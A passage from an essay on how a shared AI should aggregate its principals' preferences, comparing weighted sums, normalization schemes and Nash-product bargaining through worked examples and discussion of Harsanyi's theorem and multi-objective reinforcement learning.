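| $x^{0.5}$ | 50.5% |
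| $x^{0.9}$ | 52.5% |
| $x^{0.99}$ | 73% |
| $x$ | 100% |

A compromise at a kink in the frontier is less sensitive to estimation errors than one on a curved stretch. The cake's frontier has a kink at the even split, so with equal weights the AI still chooses that split if it overestimates Bob's utility by less than a factor of two.

If the AI relies on what people tell it about the strength of their preferences, they have an incentive to exaggerate. If Alice reports that a dollar is worth 1 to her and Bob reports 1.01, Bob receives everything, so Alice would do better to report 1.02. A cap on the reports stops the bidding, but if both report the cap, the AI is again indifferent to how the money is divided.

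### Ways to fix the scale

A designer can prevent this kind of exaggeration by normalizing the utilities, which means calculating each person's scale from their preferences and the available options. If Bob multiplies all his utilities by ten, the normalization divides them by ten. There are several ways to normalize, but on a flat frontier none of them makes a compromise strictly better than both ends.

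Range normalization sets each person's worst attainable outcome to 0 and their best to 1. In the 100-dollar example, both ranges are 100 dollars, so with equal weights every division of the money gives the same weighted sum. The tie disappears if the ranges differ. Suppose Alice has no use for more than 80 dollars. Her range is then 80 dollars, while Bob's is 100 because the AI could withhold all the money from him. Each dollar up to 80 counts 1/80 for Alice, compared with 1/100 for Bob, so the AI gives her the full 80.

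Options that the AI would never choose can also change whom it favors. Suppose it could fine Alice 100 dollars, to nobody's benefit. The range of her possible utilities would double, so each dollar she receives would count half as much in the sum, and the AI would give all the money to Bob. Under the Nash product, the possibility of the fine would not change the outcome.

Variance normalization rescales the utilities so that each person's have the same variance across the options, given a probability distribution over them. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) reports that the philosophers William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defend this method as a way to give people equal voting power. Under strong assumptions of ignorance, each person is then equally likely to change which option is chosen.

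On a flat frontier, Bob's utility is a constant minus a fixed multiple of Alice's. If the distribution covers only efficient outcomes, the normalization cancels that multiple, and those outcomes all tie. Including inefficient outcomes can break the tie, as before. If the AI gives equal probability to four options (all the money to Alice, all to Bob, an even split, and the fine), Alice's utilities vary more than Bob's. The normalization then makes a dollar to Bob count about 1.8 times as much as a dollar to Alice, so Bob gets everything.

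The economist Uzi Segal proposed weights that make all dictatorships equally bad. For the 100 dollars, the weights are equal. For the resource that serves Bob three times as well, they are 3 for Alice and 1 for Bob. The fine doesn't affect the weights, because neither Alice nor Bob would impose it as dictator. Alice's 80-dollar limit doesn't affect them either. In both cases, every efficient division has the same weighted sum.

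With two principals, Segal's weights have an advantage over the others because they never make the AI prefer a dictatorship, provided that it measures the utilities exactly. They give both dictatorships the same total, and any outcome that improves on the lotteries between them has a higher total. The AI therefore avoids both dictatorships whenever such an outcome exists. If none exists, the frontier is a straight line between the dictatorships, and the AI is indifferent among the points on it.

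### The galaxy, the slug and Wei Dai's objection

None of these scales reflects what each party could do alone. Stuart Armstrong's *Gains from trade*, a 2013 blog post, gives the example of a galaxy-spanning republic and a slug that owns at most one leaf. If both utilities are scaled to the same range, a sizeable part of the galaxy's production goes toward making leaves for the slug, and the republic would never agree to that.

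Armstrong's "mutual worth" solution uses a different scale. It sets each party's utility to 0 if there is no deal and 1 if that party could also control the other's decisions, and both parties then maximize the sum. Control over the slug would bring the republic one leaf, so gaining a leaf adds 1 to the republic's utility. A leaf adds almost nothing to the slug's utility, because the slug would gain a galaxy by controlling the republic. The republic's preferences therefore dominate the sum, as Armstrong intended.

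In the comments, Wei Dai asked what happens if Alice and Carol both have linear utility and Alice owns slightly more than Carol, for example 51 dollars to Carol's 49. Alice would gain 49 dollars by controlling Carol's money, so each dollar she receives adds 1/49 to the sum. Carol would gain 51 dollars by controlling Alice's, so each dollar she receives adds only 1/51. The sum is therefore highest when Alice has all 100 dollars. If Carol had owned slightly more than Alice, Carol would have received all the money.

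A reply described an even stranger case, in which Alice should refuse a deal that would make both her and Carol richer. The deal, offered before they trade, would give Alice 10 dollars and Carol 14. Carol would then have 63 dollars to Alice's 61, so the mutual worth solution would give Carol the combined 124. Another comment suggested fixing the no-deal point before the offer arrives. That could remove Alice's reason to refuse, but maximizing the sum would still give one of them everything.

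Armstrong agreed that Wei Dai's example was correct. He wrote that when both utilities are linear, any method that maximizes a sum will almost always pick an end of a straight segment, and he cited the fundamental theorem of linear programming. He did not consider this a strong objection to his proposal. He argued that utilities already include any aversion to risk people have, and that real valuations are complex enough that straight segments should be short.

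Armstrong was also willing to let a party lose from a deal. He argued that a party that doesn't know whom it will meet should expect to win as often as it loses, and to gain more when it wins than it gives up when it loses. A commenter replied with the example of Alice, who will meet either Carol, who is slightly richer than she is, or Dave, who owns almost nothing. Alice then has an even chance of losing everything or gaining very little. Armstrong agreed that she would prefer the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and said that his argument assumed maximum ignorance about future partners. That assumption is demanding, because most people know roughly whether they are richer or poorer than those they deal with.

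Armstrong proposed allowing only deals in which nobody loses. In Wei Dai's example, Alice and Carol would then keep what they have, since there is nothing to gain. The restriction helps less when cooperation produces a surplus. Suppose Alice could earn 41 dollars alone and Carol 39, but together they could earn 100. Getting all of it would give Alice 59 dollars more than she could earn alone and Carol 61 more, so a dollar counts slightly more for Alice. She gets 61 dollars and Carol gets 39, which means Carol gains nothing from cooperating.

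The problem can also arise without money. Another comment describes two people who collect a treasure of many objects. Suppose Bob could get a third of its value on his own and Alice could get none. The whole treasure then counts 1.5 for Bob and 1 for Alice, so she gets an object only if its share of the treasure's value is at least 1.5 times as large for her as for him. If their tastes are similar, Bob gets everything. Armstrong pointed out that if cooperation produces nearly all the value, this factor is close to 1 and Alice gets the objects she particularly likes. That is a compromise, but it depends on their having different tastes.

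### Lying about more than the scale

Normalization makes it pointless to exaggerate every utility by the same factor, but people can still lie about the shape of their preferences. Under range normalization, Bob can claim that he has no use for the hundredth dollar. His reported range is then 99 dollars, so each of those dollars counts slightly more for him than for Alice, and he receives all 99. Alice could respond by claiming to need only 98. If they know the rule and can tell only this kind of lie, each has a reason to claim less than the other until both ask for 50. The lies would then produce an even split, whereas honest reports leave the split undetermined, though lying need not work out so well in other cases.

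Wei Dai's other example has the same structure without any dishonesty. Alice and Bob own one unit of a resource each, and Alice values every unit equally. Another 0.9 units would raise Bob's utility by only 0.1, and more than that would add nothing. Because Bob has so little to gain, the mutual worth scale multiplies his utility by ten. The 0.9 units then add slightly more to the weighted sum if they go to Bob than if Alice keeps them, so he ends up with 1.9 of the 2 units. Being easy to satisfy gives Bob nearly everything here, whereas it reduced his share under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Another commenter observed that under such a system people would benefit from modifying their own preferences to care very little about anything they don't expect to control.

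Armstrong found that misreporting also affects objectives other than weighted sums. In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013), he recalled an earlier argument that, given efficiency and a few other assumptions, liars can exploit any bargaining system in some situations. His *Lying in negotiations* (2014) extends this to the claim that all bargaining solutions, including Nash's, are "maximally vulnerable to lying", meaning that a liar can obtain any outcome that an honest person with some other utility function would have obtained against the same partner.

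Under the range-normalized sum, Bob could get 99 dollars by lying if Alice is honest. Under the equal-weight Nash product, the rescaling result guarantees Alice at least half of her largest possible gain, which is an expected 50 dollars if she values money linearly, the zero point is no money and the AI can use lotteries. Bob can't push her below that by lying about how much he values his own money, but he could still gain by misrepresenting his fallback or by claiming to suffer when Alice gets money.

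### Why everyone needs the same weights

One clear advantage of bargained weights is that they coordinate separate decisions. Treutlein studies agents in distant parts of the universe who cannot communicate. If they reason alike, each agent's choice to cooperate is evidence that the others will cooperate too. Assuming that each agent's utility is the sum of what all the agents contribute to it, he proves that the combined outcome is efficient if they all maximize the same weighted sum with positive weights. When the limits of what each agent can contribute form smooth curves or surfaces, the outcome is not efficient if two agents use different weights.

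One of his examples shows where the waste comes from. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility rises by 1 for every unit that either of them spends on her. Bob's utility has diminishing returns that apply separately to each person's spending on him, so $r$ units from one of them bring him $\sqrt{2r}$. If both spend only on themselves, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. But the last units Bob spends on himself bring him much less than the first units from Alice would. If each of them spent 1.25 units on Bob and the rest on Alice, he would still get 3.16 and Alice would get 12.5.

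The Nash solution has each of them spend about 1.85 units on Bob, for utilities of about 11.3 and 3.84. At that point, another unit of utility for Bob takes 1.92 units of resource in both places. Alice and Bob could therefore separate, each maximize Alice's utility plus 1.92 times Bob's, and reach the Nash solution without further contact. The same mathematics applies to one AI that makes separate decisions in several places. If it used a weight of 1.92 for Bob in one place and 1 in another, both principals could gain by moving some of the spending on Bob from the first place to the second.

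The theorem guarantees efficiency, but not that any given player gains. Treutlein shows this for variance normalization with two players who each have two actions. If both pursue their own interests, each gets a utility of 0. Their utilities have the same variance, so the normalization gives them equal weight. The sum is then highest at an outcome worth −1 to the first player and 3 to the second, so the first player would be better off refusing to take part.

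The example is somewhat unfavorable to the weighted sum, because the first player could get at most 0 from any combination of actions. No deal could have benefited both players, so the right answer was to make none. But maximizing the normalized sum still required a deal, and the surplus that Alice and Carol produced shows that maximizing a sum can also leave one person with no gain when both could have gained.

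Treutlein concludes that cooperators should choose a point on the frontier directly, and he favors the Nash solution because different agents might independently settle on it. The cooperators can then derive the weights from the chosen point, and where the frontier is smooth, those weights are unique up to a common factor. He also rejects Armstrong's solution, partly because it can leave a party worse off. He adds that maximizing a sum is no argument in its favor, since the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions also maximize some weighted sum.

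### When bargained weights are enough

On a strictly curved frontier, positive weights select a single outcome. Principals who know the frontier can agree on a compromise, calculate the weights that select it, and rely on the AI to choose it. The curvature has to be large compared with the likely errors, as the row for $x^{0.99}$ shows. A kink in the frontier at the compromise also works and leaves more room for error.

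If the principals settle the weights before they know the frontier, the result may surprise them. Weights of 3 and 1 allow an even division only if Bob gets exactly 3 units of utility per unit of resource. If he turns out to get 3.1, the AI gives him all of the resource.

On a flat frontier, the principals need an explicit rule for breaking ties. They could tell the AI to maximize the weighted sum and then, among the outcomes that tie, choose the one with the highest Nash product. With exactly equal weights and perfect measurements, this gives Alice and Bob 50 dollars each. But estimated utilities almost never tie exactly, so the AI also needs a tolerance within which it treats outcomes as tied.

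Suppose the tolerance is 1 percent of the highest total, and getting no money has a utility of 0. The AI then divides the 100 dollars evenly if Alice's weight is between about 0.495 and 0.505. At 0.51, only outcomes that give her at least 74.50 dollars are within the tolerance, and the tie rule picks the most even of these, so Bob gets 25.50. At 0.55, he gets 5.50. The outcome no longer jumps as Alice's weight changes, but it still changes quickly. It also depends on the tolerance. At 4 percent, Alice would get only half the money with a weight of 0.51, so she and Bob would have to bargain over the tolerance as well as the weights.

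## Whether a rational AI must maximize a weighted sum

An AI that breaks ties with the Nash product, or treats near-ties as ties, no longer just maximizes a weighted sum. Defenders of the sum regard such departures as mistakes. Their main argument is a theorem about how a society should rank its options, which Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived from three premises. Applied to an AI, they are:

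- Each principal's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The AI's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- Whenever every principal is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the AI.

If all three hold, there are weights $w_i$ and a constant $c$ such that the AI's own utility function is

$$U = c + \sum_i w_i u_i.$$

The first of the four axioms, completeness, means that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Continuity means that a small enough probability of any outcome, however good or bad, can be offset. Independence, the controversial axiom, means that adding the same chance of something else to two lotteries doesn't change which one the agent prefers. The indifference premise expresses the idea that the AI has no interests apart from those of its principals.

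*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that serves humanity as a whole. One commenter thought the essay oversold its case, since the theorem's conclusion is guaranteed only if its premises hold. Anyone who wants an AI to strictly prefer a compromise on a flat frontier must therefore reject at least one of the three premises.

### Why the premises lead to a sum

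*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs very little mathematics. Suppose the AI can give Alice a hat and Bob a scarf. Each has a utility of 1 with their item and 0 without it. Let the AI's utility be 0 if neither gets anything, $W_A$ if only Alice gets her item, $W_B$ if only Bob does, and $W_{AB}$ if both do.

Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads means that both get their items and tails means that neither does. In the other, heads means that only Alice gets hers and tails means that only Bob does. Alice has a 50 percent chance of a hat either way, and Bob has a 50 percent chance of a scarf, so both are indifferent between the tosses. The AI must then be indifferent too. Since it maximizes expected utility, its utility for each toss is the average over the two results:

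$$\tfrac12 W_{AB} + \tfrac12\cdot 0 = \tfrac12 W_A + \tfrac12 W_B.$$

So $W_{AB} = W_A + W_B$, which means that the value of helping both is the sum of the values of helping each.

The same method works for smaller gains. If Alice finds a cap exactly as good as a 60 percent chance of the hat, and Bob doesn't care which she gets, the AI must also find the two equally good. Its utility for giving her the cap is then $0.6W_A$. In general, its utility is $W_A u_A + W_B u_B$, a weighted sum.

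Some people might prefer the toss that helps both or neither, because it never leaves Alice with something and Bob with nothing. But then they reject the indifference premise, because Alice and Bob are each indifferent between the two tosses.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make the theorem easier to understand without weakening any of its premises, and they assume more than Harsanyi did in 1955. Besides indifference, they require the AI to prefer any option that is better for somebody and at least as good for everyone else. They also assume that the AI can combine any outcome for Alice with any outcome for Bob, which it can't do when there is only one hat to give. They say Harsanyi's proof relied on this assumption too, although he didn't state it until 1992. They consider it harmless in ethics, where we can reason about merely possible situations, and other proofs do without it. Although the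 theorem is sound, *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) reports that Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake, which prompted a variety of later proofs.

Other papers weaken the premises and still derive a sum. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) drops the two axioms named in its title. With a finite population and suitable Pareto conditions, society's ranking still comes from adding up representations of the individuals' rankings. *Utilitarianism is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* replaces expected utility for society with some other axioms and a weaker condition, statewise dominance, which says that one lottery is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good in every state. An AI violates even this condition if it is indifferent about who gets a hat but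 strictly prefers tossing a coin for it to giving it to either person outright.

### What the theorem leaves open about the weights

The theorem guarantees that weights exist, but it does little to determine them. With only the indifference premise, some weights could be zero or negative. As *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* notes, a stronger Pareto condition makes them all positive, but they may still not be unique. For the weights to be unique, each person must also have a preference between some pair of lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent.

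If the AI always hands out all 100 dollars, Alice and Bob don't satisfy this condition, because nothing can affect one without affecting the other. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the AI's utility is $49 + 0.02x$, where $x$ is Alice's share. With weights of 1 and 0, it is $x$. Both formulas rank every division and every lottery in the same order, so an AI that gives Bob almost half the weight has the same preferences as an AI that ignores him. The two AIs differ only if they can also waste money, because only the AI that gives Bob some weight would care whether his share was burned.

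Even when the weights are unique, they depend on the units of the principals' utilities. This was one of the economist Amartya Sen's main objections to treating the theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism. Harsanyi thought that anyone who satisfies the premises must at least act as if they had compared people's gains. The principals of a shared AI would still have most of their negotiating to do, because the theorem allows weights that give Alice everything as readily as weights that give Bob everything.

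### The independence axiom

Suppose an agent prefers one lottery to another. Independence requires that this preference stay the same if we add an equal chance of some third outcome to both. The third outcome shouldn't matter because if it occurs, both choices lead to the same result, and if it doesn't, the agent faces the original choice.

An AI that maximizes the Nash product of expected gains violates this axiom. In the single-hat example with equal weights, the AI prefers a fair coin toss for the hat to giving it to Alice outright. Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that Bob will get the hat regardless of what the AI chooses.

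| AI's choice | Product originally | Alice's chance after the change | Bob's chance after the change | Product after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair toss | 0.25 | 25% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Hat to Alice | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The AI's preference reverses, which makes sense if we care about giving Alice and Bob equal chances. Bob has already had a chance, so it is Alice's turn. An expected-utility maximizer can't reason this way, because it has to ignore the possibility that Bob gets the hat whatever it chooses.

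*On The Independence Axiom* describes the other three axioms as relatively uncontroversial and independence as the source of most of the structure. The usual argument for independence is that an agent who violates it may pay to undo its own plans. McCarthy and colleagues' result covers all preferences that satisfy a strong form of independence, which suggests that critics of the weighted sum gain little by rejecting completeness or continuity alone.

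### Diamond's coin

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that independence is reasonable for a person's own choices but not for a society's. In a simple version of his example, Alice and Bob have equal claims to one indivisible good. If society is indifferent between giving it to Alice and giving it to Bob, independence requires society to be indifferent between either of these and letting a fair coin toss decide. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Bob a chance he would not have if the good went straight to Alice.

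Harsanyi replied in 1975 that social choices should meet the same standards of rationality as individual ones, and that giving artificial randomization a moral role leads to highly counterintuitive policies. For example, if a chance for Bob has value in itself, it must be worth giving something up for. Suppose the only lottery available is a faulty machine that gives the hat to Alice 1 percent of the time, to Bob 1 percent of the time, and otherwise destroys it. Using the machine has a Nash product of 0.0001 and giving the hat to Alice has a product of 0, so an AI that maximizes the Nash product uses the machine.

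That is a serious objection to the Nash product, but not to every rule that ranks a fair toss above giving the hat to either person. An AI that maximizes the sum of the square roots of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities also prefers the toss. It would use a faulty machine that gave them equal chances, instead of giving the hat to one of them, only if the probability of destroying the hat was below one half. We can therefore accept Diamond's point and still limit how much expected utility the AI may give up to make the chances equal.

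A defender of independence can also try to count fairness as part of the outcomes. Losing a fair toss may be different from losing without having had a chance. If Bob minds losing without a chance more, his utilities should reflect that. Suppose losing a fair toss is worth $e$ to the loser instead of 0. With weights that add up to 1, the toss then has a weighted sum of $0.5 + e/2$. At weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the AI prefers the toss to giving Alice the hat whenever $e$ is above 0.02, and this violates none of the axioms.

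But Bob may want only the hat. We could still make the AI's own utility function value a fair procedure, so that it prefers "Alice has the hat after a fair toss" to "Alice has the hat without a toss." Alice and Bob would both be indifferent between these outcomes, so the AI would violate the indifference premise instead of independence. Its preference for fairness would come from itself or its designers, not from either principal.

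### A theorem about what people can't agree to

Some defenders of the Nash product accept the proof but see the theorem as an impossibility result, because it implies that when the trade-off is linear, a shared AI can't both maximize expected utility and carry out a voluntary agreement.

Suppose Alice and Bob could each get 20 dollars alone and 100 together, and are negotiating over the weights of a shared AI that maximizes a weighted sum of their payoffs. With unequal weights, one of them gets nothing and would do better alone. With equal weights, neither is assured of more than 20 dollars. So there are no weights that both have reason to accept. If the AI instead maximizes the Nash product with a weight of $w$ for Alice, she gets $20 + 60w$ dollars and Bob gets the rest, so both do better than they would alone whenever $w$ is strictly between 0 and 1.

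The argument is correct about weights fixed in advance on a flat frontier, but it doesn't rule out agreement between the parties. A wide range of weights leads to an even split of the cake. When dividing the money, the parties could toss a coin to decide who gets the larger weight. Each would then expect 50 dollars on average instead of 20, and the AI they build after the toss would satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises.

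Neither Alice nor Bob violates independence by agreeing to this toss. Alice would rather have the larger weight for certain than toss for it, and she would rather toss than let Bob have it. Only the pair, treated as a single agent, strictly prefers the toss to both of its results. The theorem therefore implies that an AI that maximizes expected utility will never have this preference, but the people who build it can still use a toss. They need some way to hold the loser to the result, because the loser would rather take the 20 dollars and leave.

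### A caution that nobody has

The best defense of the weighted sum is that utilities already reflect any dislike of risk, because they represent people's choices between lotteries. If Alice and Bob value money by its square root, a sum of their utilities favors the even split over a fair toss without any adjustment by the aggregator. If their utilities are linear, neither objects to the toss.

*Total utilitarianism is fine* argues that an AI should prefer equality only as much as Alice or Bob prefers certainty. An aggregator with additional curvature, such as the Nash product or maximin, makes the AI more cautious than the people it serves. The essay accepts that only such an aggregator can single out a compromise on a straight frontier, although a sum can do so on a "convex" one (meaning one that bulges outward). But it argues that anyone who feels Alice and Bob would want a fair division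 has given them the wrong utility functions.

The essay makes the same point about Charlie, who doesn't yet know whether he will be born as Alice or as Bob. If he wouldn't mind the risk as either of them, he has no reason to mind it beforehand. The essay presents this as a rejection of the veil of ignorance, but Harsanyi used a veil to argue for the sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain his impartial-observer theorem, in which a rational observer has an equal chance of taking anyone's place and adopts that person's tastes along with it. With the 100 dollars and linear utility on a common scale, this observer expects

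$$\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12(100-x) = 50$$

however the AI divides the money, and so doesn't object to giving Alice all of it.

Armstrong's 2013 defense of his bargaining proposal rests on the same idea. He argued that since someone may land at either end of a straight segment, the middle is no better in expectation. A commenter objected that no utility function over resources accurately describes how people feel about risk. The reply was that although humans don't maximize expected utility, there are strong arguments that an AI would.

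### Testing the defense on linear utility

Alice and Bob are a good test case because their utilities are linear. We can compare three plans for the 100 dollars, using weights of 0.51 and 0.49 in the sum and equal weights in the products.

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Weighted sum | Product of expected gains | Average product after the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
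| Fair toss for everything | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Everything to Alice | 100 | 0 | 51 | 0 | 0 |

The defense is right about the first two plans. Before the toss, neither Alice nor Bob gains anything from replacing it with a certain 50 dollars. An AI that strictly prefers the split is more cautious than either of them and violates the indifference premise. An AI that maximized the average product after the toss would have this preference.

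But an AI that maximizes the product of expected gains is indifferent between the split and the toss, as Alice and Bob are, so it adds no caution about risk. Unlike the weighted-sum AI, it rejects the third plan, which involves no risk. Bob objects to that plan because he wants money and is certain to get none. He can object without disliking risk or caring about equality, and his utility function contains no mistake to correct.

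Armstrong's argument is weak because it assumes that either party could turn out to be the one the AI favors. Sometimes that is true. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on an equal-weight AI before they know which of their banks will pay a 5 percent bonus, and each bank is equally likely to pay it. Maximizing the sum gives all the money to the person with the bonus, so each expects 52.50 dollars. Always splitting the money evenly gives each an expected 51.25. Both do better under the sum, and neither should complain afterward that the AI took a risk they had accepted. But once they know that Alice's weight is 0.51 and that there is no bonus, Bob has no chance of getting the money.

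The essay derives its conclusion from the indifference premise, which it interprets as requiring the AI to combine the principals' attitudes to risk without adding one of its own. But the product of expected gains also satisfies this premise. If every principal is indifferent between two lotteries, each principal's expected gain is the same in both, so the product is the same too. To rule out the product, a defender of the sum needs the separate premise that the AI itself maximizes expected utility. That premise is about how a shared AI should choose, and it doesn't follow from Alice and Bob's attitudes to risk.

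### Principals who break the rules or disagree about the facts

Real people may not satisfy the expected utility axioms either. In experiments, many people prefer a certain 3,000 dollars to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, but also prefer a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. Each option in the second pair is equivalent to a 25 percent chance of getting the corresponding option in the first pair and a 75 percent chance of getting nothing, so the independence axiom rules out holding both preferences.

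If Bob has these preferences and Alice doesn't care about the choice, the AI must either follow his preferences and violate independence itself, or satisfy independence by sometimes overriding the only person who cares. This isn't a particular reason to prefer the Nash product, since Nash also assumed that both bargainers maximize expected utility. Without that assumption, neither a weighted sum nor a product of expected utilities describes what Bob wants.

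The indifference premise and its stronger Pareto versions look weaker when people agree for incompatible reasons. Suppose Alice is 90 percent sure that it will rain tomorrow and Bob is 90 percent sure that it won't. The AI could divide the 100 dollars evenly, or it could pay 20 dollars to arrange a bet in which Alice gets the other 80 if it rains and Bob gets them if it doesn't. Each expects 72 dollars from the bet and 50 from the split, so both want the bet. But the bet leaves them with 80 dollars in total whether or not it rains, instead of 100, so an AI that weights them equally and uses its own beliefs would refuse it.

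Nakamura (2025) examines the general problem that when people have their own probabilities as well as their own utilities, the Pareto principle leads to an impossibility unless they share the same beliefs. One response is to apply the principle only where people agree about the odds. That would keep the AI from arranging the bet on the weather, but it wouldn't change the original 100-dollar problem. Alice and Bob agree on the odds of a fair coin, so disagreements about facts can't explain why one of them should get all the money.

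### What the utilities measure

Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that the resulting sum may not be a sum of welfare, even if every premise is accepted. The utilities in the theorem represent preferences between lotteries, and nothing in the proof connects them to how well people's lives go.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example with two people who could have five units of welfare each, or ten for one and none for the other. Total welfare is the same in both cases, but if utility is the square root of welfare, total utility is about 4.47 in the equal case and 3.16 in the unequal one. An AI that maximizes the sum of utilities would then give priority to the worse off. Getting from Harsanyi's theorem to utilitarianism would also require showing that utility rises in proportion to welfare, which means that it is rational to be neutral about risks to one's own welfare.

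The gap between preferences and welfare can also weaken the defense of the sum. Suppose Alice and Bob gamble as though every dollar were worth the same, but their welfare rises only with the square root of their money. An AI that maximizes weighted utility at 0.51 and 0.49 gives Alice everything. If it maximized weighted welfare instead, she would get about 52 dollars and Bob 48. A curved aggregator could then correct for the difference between what people choose and what is good for them, rather than add needless risk aversion. But such an AI would prefer an equal division to a fair coin toss for all the money, although both principals are indifferent, so it would override their preferences for the sake of their welfare.

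Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" refers to one precise quantity. If it doesn't, there is no independent scale of well-being that utility could fail to match, and Harsanyi has shown as much as anyone could coherently ask. Other ways to measure welfare require their own assumptions. For example, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a method based on how many years in one state are as good as one year in a better state, which assumes that welfare adds up over a lifetime.

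They also point out that Harsanyi's premises are compatible with treating everyone alike only if everyone has the same attitude to risks to their welfare. Suppose welfare is comparable between people, and it makes no moral difference which of two people has which level. The premises then require everyone's utility to depend on welfare in the same way. If Alice is cautious about risks to her welfare and Bob isn't cautious about risks to his, the AI can't satisfy the premises and also be impartial in this sense.

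### Where the two sides part

If Alice and Bob can toss a trusted coin before they build the AI, the two sides may recommend nearly the same thing, since Alice and Bob can each expect 50 dollars from either the toss or an even split. Neither side needs to think that Alice or Bob should be averse to the risk of the toss.

The disagreement is about what kind of thing a shared AI is. If it is a single agent, its choices should be consistent, as one person's would be, and independence is a natural requirement. If it is a way of carrying out an agreement between people, it may reasonably take into account the chance each person had of getting what they wanted, even if they didn't get it. Harsanyi's theorem can't settle this, because it assumes that the AI chooses as a single rational agent would.

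They also disagree about whether every principal must expect to gain, even if that lowers the total. Suppose the only way to toss for the hat carries a 2 percent risk of destroying it. With weights of 0.51 for Alice and 0.49 for Bob, giving Alice the hat scores 0.51, while a toss that gives each of them a 49 percent chance scores 0.49, so an AI that maximizes the sum gives the hat to Alice. If Alice and Bob each paid for half of the AI, Bob has good reason to insist on the toss. But if a donor built the AI to do as much good as possible with a hat that neither of them owned, Bob has no contribution to withdraw, and the donor may reasonably decide that giving Bob a chance isn't worth the risk to the hat.

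## One decision or a whole policy, before or after chance is resolved

Bob insists on tossing for the hat because of the chance it gives him before the coin lands. Once it has landed, one of the two has the hat and the other has nothing. Whether the Nash product favors the toss therefore depends on when the AI multiplies. If it works out the expected utilities first, a fair toss scores 1/4 and giving the hat to either person scores 0, as before. If it multiplies the utilities that result and then averages the products, the toss scores

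$$\tfrac12(1\cdot 0)+\tfrac12(0\cdot 1)=0,$$

which is also the score of every other use of the hat, including throwing it away.

All curved aggregators have this ambiguity. The weighted sum doesn't, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

### Expected utilities or actual results

An ex ante objective applies the aggregator to expected utilities, while an ex post objective applies it to the utilities in each possible outcome and then averages the results. The same distinction exists in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an AI learns by trial and error to collect several rewards at once. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls the ex ante version the scalarization of the expected return and the ex post version the expectation of the scalarized return. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*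 (2021), the ex ante version is more common in that field.

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the two versions and the weighted sum each lead to a different choice. The AI has three actions, and the scores fit total returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9).

| AI's choice | Product of expected returns | Product of actual returns |
|---|---|---|
| Either lopsided action | 9 | 9 |
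| The middle action | 16 | 16 |
| A fair toss between the lopsided actions | 25 | 9, however the coin lands |

Maximizing the weighted sum selects a lopsided action, maximizing the ex ante product selects the toss, and maximizing the ex post product selects the middle action. The toss gives each principal an expected return of 5, compared with 4 from the middle action. If the returns are utilities in the sense used so far, both principals prefer the toss, and an AI that maximizes the ex post product overrides their preference.

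In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) choose the ex post version. They prefer a certain result slightly below 0.5 for each user to a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1), because the toss is unfair every time and balances only on average. But their objective also ranks a certain 0.01 for each user above the toss, even though the toss gives each user an expected 0.5, fifty times as much.

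Whether that is a mistake depends on what the numbers measure. Rewards in reinforcement learning are often simple counts, such as completed deliveries, which don't reflect anyone's attitude to risk. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends the ex ante version when a user benefits from many runs of a policy and the ex post version when only one run matters. The 2014 survey gives the example of a patient who has only one course of treatment and cares little about the average over many. But if the numbers are utilities, they already include the patient's dislike of risk, and the ex post version counts it twice.

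Kim and colleagues' framework can separate each principal's caution from the curvature of the aggregator. It first transforms the returns of each run, using a function that can represent each principal's attitude to risk. It then takes expectations and applies the aggregator last. If Alice and Bob value returns by their square root, the toss and the middle action are both worth 2 to each of them, and the AI is indifferent. If they are more cautious than that, the AI takes the middle action.

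An ex post objective also has to specify the exact formula. The product, its square root (the geometric mean, for two people) and its logarithm all rank the options alike ex ante, but their rankings can differ ex post. For example, an even chance of (6, 6) or (1, 1) has a higher average product than a certain (4, 4), 18.5 against 16, but a lower average geometric mean, 3.5 against 4. Alice and Bob each expect 3.5 from the gamble and would rather have the certain 4, so an AI that maximizes the average product would gamble against the wishes of both. Fan and colleagues use the geometric mean and Kim and colleagues use logarithms in their example, and an AI using either formula would reject this gamble.

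The ex ante version has critics too. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who apply the Nash product to moral theories instead of people, discuss a donor torn between two charities. If the donor's values are linear, the product is the same whether the donor splits the budget or tosses a suitably weighted coin to decide which charity gets all of it. They doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy with the coin. They infer that either the donor's values are not linear, or splitting is no better than giving everything to one charity. For a shared AI, the second possibility is easier to accept, since Alice and Bob can say whether they object to the coin toss.

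### How hard each version is to optimize

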